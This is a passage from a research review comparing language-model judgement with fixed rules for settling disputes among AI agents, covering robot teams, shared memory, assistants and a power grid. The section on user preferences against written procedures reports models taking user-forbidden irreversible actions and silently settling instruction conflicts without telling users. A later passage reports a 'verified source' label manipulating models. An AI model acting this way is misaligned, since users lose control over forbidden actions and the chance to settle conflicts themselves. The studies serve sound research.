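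The other rows are harder to use. Models that contribute generously to a group fund tend to produce reports of higher quality but lower accuracy and completeness. The two games with a common resource are nearly identical, yet they have large effects in opposite directions. Statistical models often produce such pairs when two measures overlap, so neither estimate is very informative alone. The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions, but the game scores differ only between the 41 models, so the estimates are probably less certain than they would be with 3,473 independent observations.

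Kumar and colleagues present these results as associations and don't claim that a cooperative disposition causes better reports, but one of their experiments bears on that question. When they asked models to think about the other players' beliefs and goals, the models played closer to the best collective outcome in the games. In the science task, the same kind of instruction made reports slightly more complete but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

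The games could still help rule out unsuitable models. Playing all six takes about a minute and a half, compared with about ten minutes for one run of the science task, and about 20 repetitions give a stable estimate.

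## Disputes inside teams of language-model agents: judgement or fixed rules

Agents working as a team will sometimes choose the same job, record contradictory facts or receive incompatible instructions. A language model is a natural candidate for a general resolver because it can read almost any dispute described in words. The alternative is a fixed rule, such as "the agent with the lowest number wins", which a program can apply without understanding the dispute.

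Four studies from 2026 test one or both approaches, in robot teams, shared memory, software assistants and a power grid.

### Robots that want the same goal

In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026) placed two to six simulated robots on a grid with obstacles and as many goals as robots. Each robot had to reach a different goal, and they measured makespan, the number of steps until the last robot arrived.

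Each robot's language model ranked the goals, and the robots exchanged their rankings once. When several robots chose the same goal, the baseline gave it to the one with the lowest number. This rule comes from Ismayilov, Meriaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models*. The new method lets the models decide:

1. Each robot in the dispute asks its own copy of the same model which robot should get the goal. The prompt lists the distances and the team's payoff from each possible agreement, and explains that the other robots are asking identical copies.
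2. If all the copies name the same robot, it takes the goal and the others go to their next choice.
3. If they disagree, the robots wait one step and ask again, with the candidates in reverse order.
4. If they still disagree, a random draw decides.

In the researchers' example, robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both prefer G. The lowest-number rule gives G to robot 1, so robot 2 must go to H and the team needs 8 steps. If both models name robot 2 instead, it reaches G in 4 steps and robot 1 reaches H in 5, so the team needs 5.

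Seven small, openly available models decided 8,511 conflicts. The table gives the average makespan when each model's rankings were combined with either the fixed rule or the model's own decisions.

| Model | Fixed rule | Model decides | Copies agree at first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.37 | 13.74 | 96.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 14.06 | 13.78 | 99.0% |
| Phi-4 14B | 15.26 | 14.26 | 90.2% |
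| Ministral 3 8B | 16.21 | 14.77 | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 18.13 | 15.37 | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 18.16 | 17.07 | 70.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.26 | 17.36 | 60.6% |

On average, every model beat the fixed rule, by 0.28 to 2.76 steps. The best possible assignment averaged 13.17 steps. A greedy method that used only each robot's distance to its nearest goal, with no language model, averaged 16.11 steps, which was better than both Llama models.

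The initial rankings mattered more than the method of resolving conflicts. With the same fixed rule, makespan ranged from 14.06 to 18.26 depending on which model had ranked the goals. Qwen2.5-VL's copies agreed almost as often as Gemma's, but Qwen's rankings caused more than twice as many conflicts.

The lowest-number rule is also a weak baseline because it ignores distance. The prompt already contained the payoff from each agreement, so a short program could have picked the agreement with the highest payoff and broken ties by number. Copies of this program would always have agreed on the best outcome for that conflict. Sinishaw and colleagues did not test such a rule. Their results show that models can use information about distance that the baseline ignores, but not that a language model is needed to use it.

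Fixed rules can perform very differently, so a comparison between a language model and "a fixed rule" can depend heavily on which rule is chosen. Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments*, sent six scripted agents through a doorway under five rules. When the program rejected every move that competed for the same space, only 31% of the agents reached their goals in time. Giving priority to one agent, whether by number, random ticket or rotation, raised this to between 89% and 92%.

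The robots also ran identical models and shared a payoff, which made agreement more likely. Robots from different manufacturers might agree less often, like the two driving models that Hammond and colleagues trained on different conventions.

### Contradictory entries in a shared memory

Teams of agents often keep a shared memory that any agent can read and update. The simplest rule for contradictory entries is "the last write wins", which means a new entry replaces the old one whether or not the new one is correct.

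Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab (2026), in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe a procedure that compares the evidence without using a language model. It gives each entry a score between 0 and 1:

Ψ = (*R* + *C* + *T*)/3.

- *R* is recency. It starts at 1 and halves every 24 hours by default.
- *C* is the strength of the evidence, which depends on its type and relevance. A fully relevant database record gets 0.90, for example, and an agent's unsupported claim gets 0.30.
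- *T* is trust, the share of the agent's earlier claims on the subject that outside checks confirmed. A new agent starts at 0.5.

If the scores differ by at least 0.05, the procedure keeps the higher-scoring entry and archives the other. If they are closer, it *abstains*, leaving the existing entry active and storing the new one beside it as an unresolved alternative.

Suppose an agent with a trust score of 0.8 used a database record yesterday to log 40 boxes in a stockroom. A new agent now claims, without evidence, that there are 14.

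| Entry | Recency | Evidence | Trust | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 boxes | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| 14 boxes | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.60 |

The old entry wins, whereas a "last write wins" rule would have replaced it. If the old entry were a month old, its recency would be almost 0 and its score 0.57, so the procedure would keep both entries. Lowering the score with age makes sense for a stock count, but a date of birth doesn't become less reliable over time. The formula is general, but someone has to choose how quickly each kind of fact goes out of date, and Jlassi and colleagues used different settings for different datasets.

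They tested the procedure on rumours from Twitter, questions answered from web sources, and an artificial dataset. *Coverage* is the share of cases a method decides, and *precision* is the share of those decisions that are correct. A *wrong overwrite* is a decision that picks a false entry when the correct one was available.

| Dataset | Method | Coverage | Precision | Wrong overwrites per 100 decisions |
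|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rumours | Scoring | 73.7% | 17.7% | not measurable |
| | Last write wins | 100% | 16.0% | not measurable |
| Web questions | Scoring | 20.6% | 42.2% | 3.9 |
| | Last write wins | 89.5% | 38.4% | 12.2 |
| Artificial data | Scoring | 57.7% | 69.2% | 12.7 |
| | Last write wins | 96.6% | 58.8% | 23.3 |

Precision was higher with scoring on all three datasets, but the difference was statistically significant only on the artificial one. The reductions in wrong overwrites were significant on both datasets where the researchers could measure them.

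The web results are weaker than they look. Every source in that dataset had the same recency and trust, so a version of the procedure that used only trust could not choose between contradictory entries. That version still decided 85 of the 495 cases, presumably because the entries in them did not conflict. The full procedure decided 102, so it seems to have settled only about 17 real disputes. It got 7 of them right.

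Whether abstaining is worthwhile depends on how much harm it does to leave a question open. On the artificial data, scoring avoided 523 wrong overwrites but left 1,342 more cases undecided. If those are the only harms that count, scoring is the better method when a wrong overwrite does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as an undecided case. For the web questions, the threshold is about 6.8 times. The difference in harm might well be large enough for a hospital's records, but it might not be for an assistant that has to answer every question. Someone also has to settle the undecided cases eventually, and the study did not measure that work.

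### The case against a model as judge

Jlassi and colleagues give several reasons for not asking a language model to choose between entries. Such a judge may favour whichever candidate comes first or is longest. It may rely on agents' reported confidence, which they can exaggerate, and attackers can write text to mislead it. Its decisions also can't be replayed exactly, which makes them hard to audit. The researchers took these reasons from earlier work and did not test a model judge themselves.

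Research on models that judge answers to questions supports some of the objections better than others. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges and found almost no preference for longer answers. The effect of the order in which answers appeared depended on the model. If each pair is shown in both orders, an unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was within 0.2 percentage points of that, while Qwen 3 8B was 19.2 points away. Designers can detect this bias by asking the judge again with the order reversed.

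The objection about replay is stronger. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times on identical inputs, at the setting meant to remove randomness. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10%. Verdicts in close cases changed much more often, and those are the disputes for which a team most needs a judge. A system can save a verdict and its stated reasons, but an auditor who runs the case again may get a different verdict.

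Repeatable decisions can still be bad. Qwen 3 8B was among the most consistent judges that Norman and colleagues tested, as well as the most biased by position. The lowest-number rule for robots is an extreme case because it always gives the same answer and always favours the same robot.

Designers can also combine the two approaches. *LatticeMind* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared memory in which a program first looks for conflicts and a language model decides only those the program can't settle. The memory keeps the losing claims and records their status. On 75 questions with contradictory sources, this system answered 97% correctly, compared with 60% for a model that judged between the agents' answers.

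The model's rulings explain only part of that difference. In a separate test on 50 questions, removing them lowered accuracy from 96% to 82%, still far above the plain judge's result. Much of the benefit may come from storing each claim with its evidence. The plain judge did slightly better than LatticeMind at scheduling meetings (87% against 80%), but that test had only 15 problems.

### A user's preferences against written procedures

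Many assistants receive instructions from two sources that nobody has ranked: a memory of the user's preferences and past work, and a set of written procedures, often called "skills", supplied by a developer or employer. For example, the memory may indicate that the user deploys software to an old server, while the procedure requires a new one.

Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested three openly available models on 52 such conflicts, in 1,383 runs. In some runs the models had to use their own judgement, and in others the prompt contained a rule to always put the written procedure first. Neither source was defined as correct, so the study measured how often each model followed the procedure. Each cell gives this percentage, first without the rule and then with it.

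| Model | Facts | Format of the answer | Steps to follow | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52 → 41 | 39 → 65 | 48 → 36 | 77 → 92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81 → 87 | 32 → 83 | 84 → 92 | 97 → 97 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 88 → 100 | 87 → 97 | 94 → 100 | 28 → 90 |

Without the rule, the models followed the procedure in 28% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the kind of conflict. They differed most on permissions. In one example, the user has forbidden database migrations without approval, but the procedure requires an immediate migration if the program finds a mismatch. In such conflicts, Llama 3.3 70B nearly always took the forbidden action, and GPT-OSS-20B usually refused. A company that switched from one model to the other could reverse its assistant's behaviour without changing any instructions.

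The order of the text also mattered. In the runs that produced these figures, the user's memory was closer to the task than the written procedure was. When Pandey put the procedure closer instead, all three models followed it more often on facts and steps, by 6 to 28 percentage points.

The rule, one general sentence about precedence, made the two larger models more obedient overall. But it also made GPT-OSS-20B, which had mostly respected users' bans on irreversible actions, ignore them in 90% of runs. Someone who added the rule to settle arguments about server addresses would also have removed a safety limit.

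A rule in a prompt is not fixed in the way the scoring formula is, because a model still has to interpret and apply it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, gave models instructions with up to 12 numbered priority levels. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, completed only 42.7% of the tasks while obeying every instruction that should have taken precedence. In a test of six models, changing the priority numbers but not their order changed the pass-or-fail result on 4% to 17% of tasks. If precedence matters, a program could apply the rule first and give the model only the instruction that takes precedence. The program would need to recognise the conflict, which is easy for two server addresses but harder for two paragraphs of advice.

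The models rarely told the user about a conflict. In 89% of Pandey's runs, the assistant neither mentioned it nor asked what to do. When it acted by calling a tool, it almost never wrote any text. The 89% figure comes from a simple keyword search, which may have missed some indirect mentions, but a much larger study found the same pattern. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) scored nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 models. When two instructions conflicted and a model followed one of them, it flagged the conflict at most 2.92% of the time.

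Models can abstain by asking the user, and they could do this more often. GPT-OSS-20B asked the user in 31 baseline runs, but in only 11 runs with the precedence rule. The rule therefore hid some conflicts from the user as well as settling them.

Pandey wrote all 52 scenarios alone and tested no leading commercial models, so the percentages may not apply to current assistants.

### One resolution stage for a power grid

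A power company may run several applications that control the same equipment. In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) simulated two of them at an hour when electricity was expensive. One would run the diesel generators and discharge the batteries to reduce costs. The other would save fuel and charge the batteries to prepare for emergencies.

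Both applications send their requests to a single resolution stage, which settles on one value for each device before any command reaches the equipment. Developers can therefore write an application without knowing which others it will conflict with. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents each application and can keep its objective private.

The agents begin by requesting their ideal settings. In later rounds, each decides how far to move towards the current compromise, and a tool finds the settings at that distance that harm its objective least. The researchers tried three ways of reaching a decision:

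- The two agents exchange offers directly until they agree.
- A third language-model agent acts as mediator and proposes compromises.
- A fixed formula calculates each compromise as a weighted average of the requests.

In the formula, an agent's weight is the distance from its *first* request to the last compromise, divided by the distance from its *current* request to the same point. An agent that has moved halfway to that compromise has a weight of 2.

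An invented example with rounded numbers shows the effect. The cost agent first asks for 0.6 megawatts from the diesel generators and 0.3 from the batteries. The emergency agent asks for 0 from the generators and −0.3 from the batteries, where the minus sign means charging. The first compromise is the midpoint, with 0.3 from the generators and 0 from the batteries. The cost agent then accepts the compromise on the generators but not on the batteries, so it asks for 0.3 from each and gets a weight of 1.41. The emergency agent moves halfway to the compromise on both, to 0.15 and −0.15, and gets a weight of 2. The new compromise is about 0.21 from the generators and 0.04 from the batteries. The cost agent has gained some battery power by giving way on generator power, which it needs less.

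The table gives the average success of each application over 20 trials, where 1 is its best possible result and 0 its worst.

| Method | Cost | Emergency preparation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct negotiation | 0.67 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Model as mediator | 0.51 | 0.63 | 1.14 |
| Fixed formula | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1.19 |
| Midpoint of the first requests | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

All three methods beat the midpoint. Direct negotiation had the highest total and reached Pareto-optimal settings, but its results varied most between trials and were often lopsided. Poudel and colleagues report that adding structure made the outcomes more consistent and fairer but less efficient. The averages don't show the gain in fairness, since the gap between the two applications was 0.07 under both direct negotiation and the formula, and larger under the mediator.

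In the researchers' sample trials, direct negotiation took 5 rounds and the mediator took 9. Under the formula, the agents had not agreed after 10 rounds because the emergency agent refused to let the batteries discharge. The stage then used the last weighted average, so a deadlock still produced a decision. All these results come from two applications and a single hour of the day.

The formula always gives the same result for the same requests, but language models choose those requests, so the final settings vary from trial to trial.

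### Which advantages the studies tested

Supporters of model judgement usually emphasise flexibility, while supporters of fixed rules emphasise predictability, easy auditing, resistance to manipulation and low cost. The four studies tested some of these claims more thoroughly than others.

| Quality | What they measured | What they only argued |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Nothing directly | Agents that use ordinary language make it easier to add applications |
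| Predictability | Agreement between copies, effects of text order, variation between trials, exact replay | |
| Ease of audit | How often models disclosed a conflict | Separate scores make a decision easy to explain |
| Resistance to manipulation | Nothing | Ignoring agents' stated confidence prevents exaggeration |
| Cost | Delay when writing to memory, rounds of negotiation in sample trials | Robots could manage with fewer messages |

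Flexibility is the main reason to use a language model, yet no study tested its resolver on an unfamiliar kind of dispute. Each resolver had a prompt, and sometimes tools, designed for one kind. The power-grid framework is meant to work in other settings, but a designer would still have to write the objective and the tool that searches for compromises for each application.

The evidence on predictability favours fixed rules, although a rule that always gives the same answer to the same input can still produce different results if the order of the inputs changes. When Jlassi and colleagues replayed memory updates one at a time, they got the same final state every time. When agents submitted the same updates simultaneously, the final state matched in 30% of runs on one workload and in none on two others. No data was lost, but different entries ended up active.

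*Ease of audit* depends on what a system records. The memory procedure keeps the scores and the rejected entry, so an auditor can see why the procedure chose 40 boxes over 14. An assistant that follows one of two conflicting instructions without saying so leaves no record of the conflict. Designers could require a model to report each conflict before acting, but none of the four studies tested this.

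None of these studies tested a resolver by attacking it, so their claims about manipulation are based on the resolvers' designs. Jlassi and colleagues block an entry that keeps switching between values, which prevents agents from winning by repetition, but they acknowledge that an authorised agent could still mislabel its evidence. Under the power-grid formula, an agent that exaggerates its first request gets more weight later, at least until it reaches the limits of the equipment. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that, without an explicit rule, models may favour whoever writes most assertively. Laddha and colleagues cite some evidence for this kind of weakness from an experiment by Kumar and Chopra, in which a note labelled "verified source" made seven of eight models change between 45% and 88% of their correct trivia answers to wrong ones.

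No study compared how much time or money models and rules need to settle a dispute. The memory procedure averaged 0.5 to 0.8 seconds per update, which is slow for a formula, but most of that time presumably went on checking and storing the entry. Norman and colleagues list model prices for April 2026 of $0.15 to $5 per million input tokens. If a description of a dispute takes 1,000 tokens, having a model read a million disputes once would cost $150 to $5,000. The robots' method costs at least twice as much because every robot in a dispute asks its own copy of the model.
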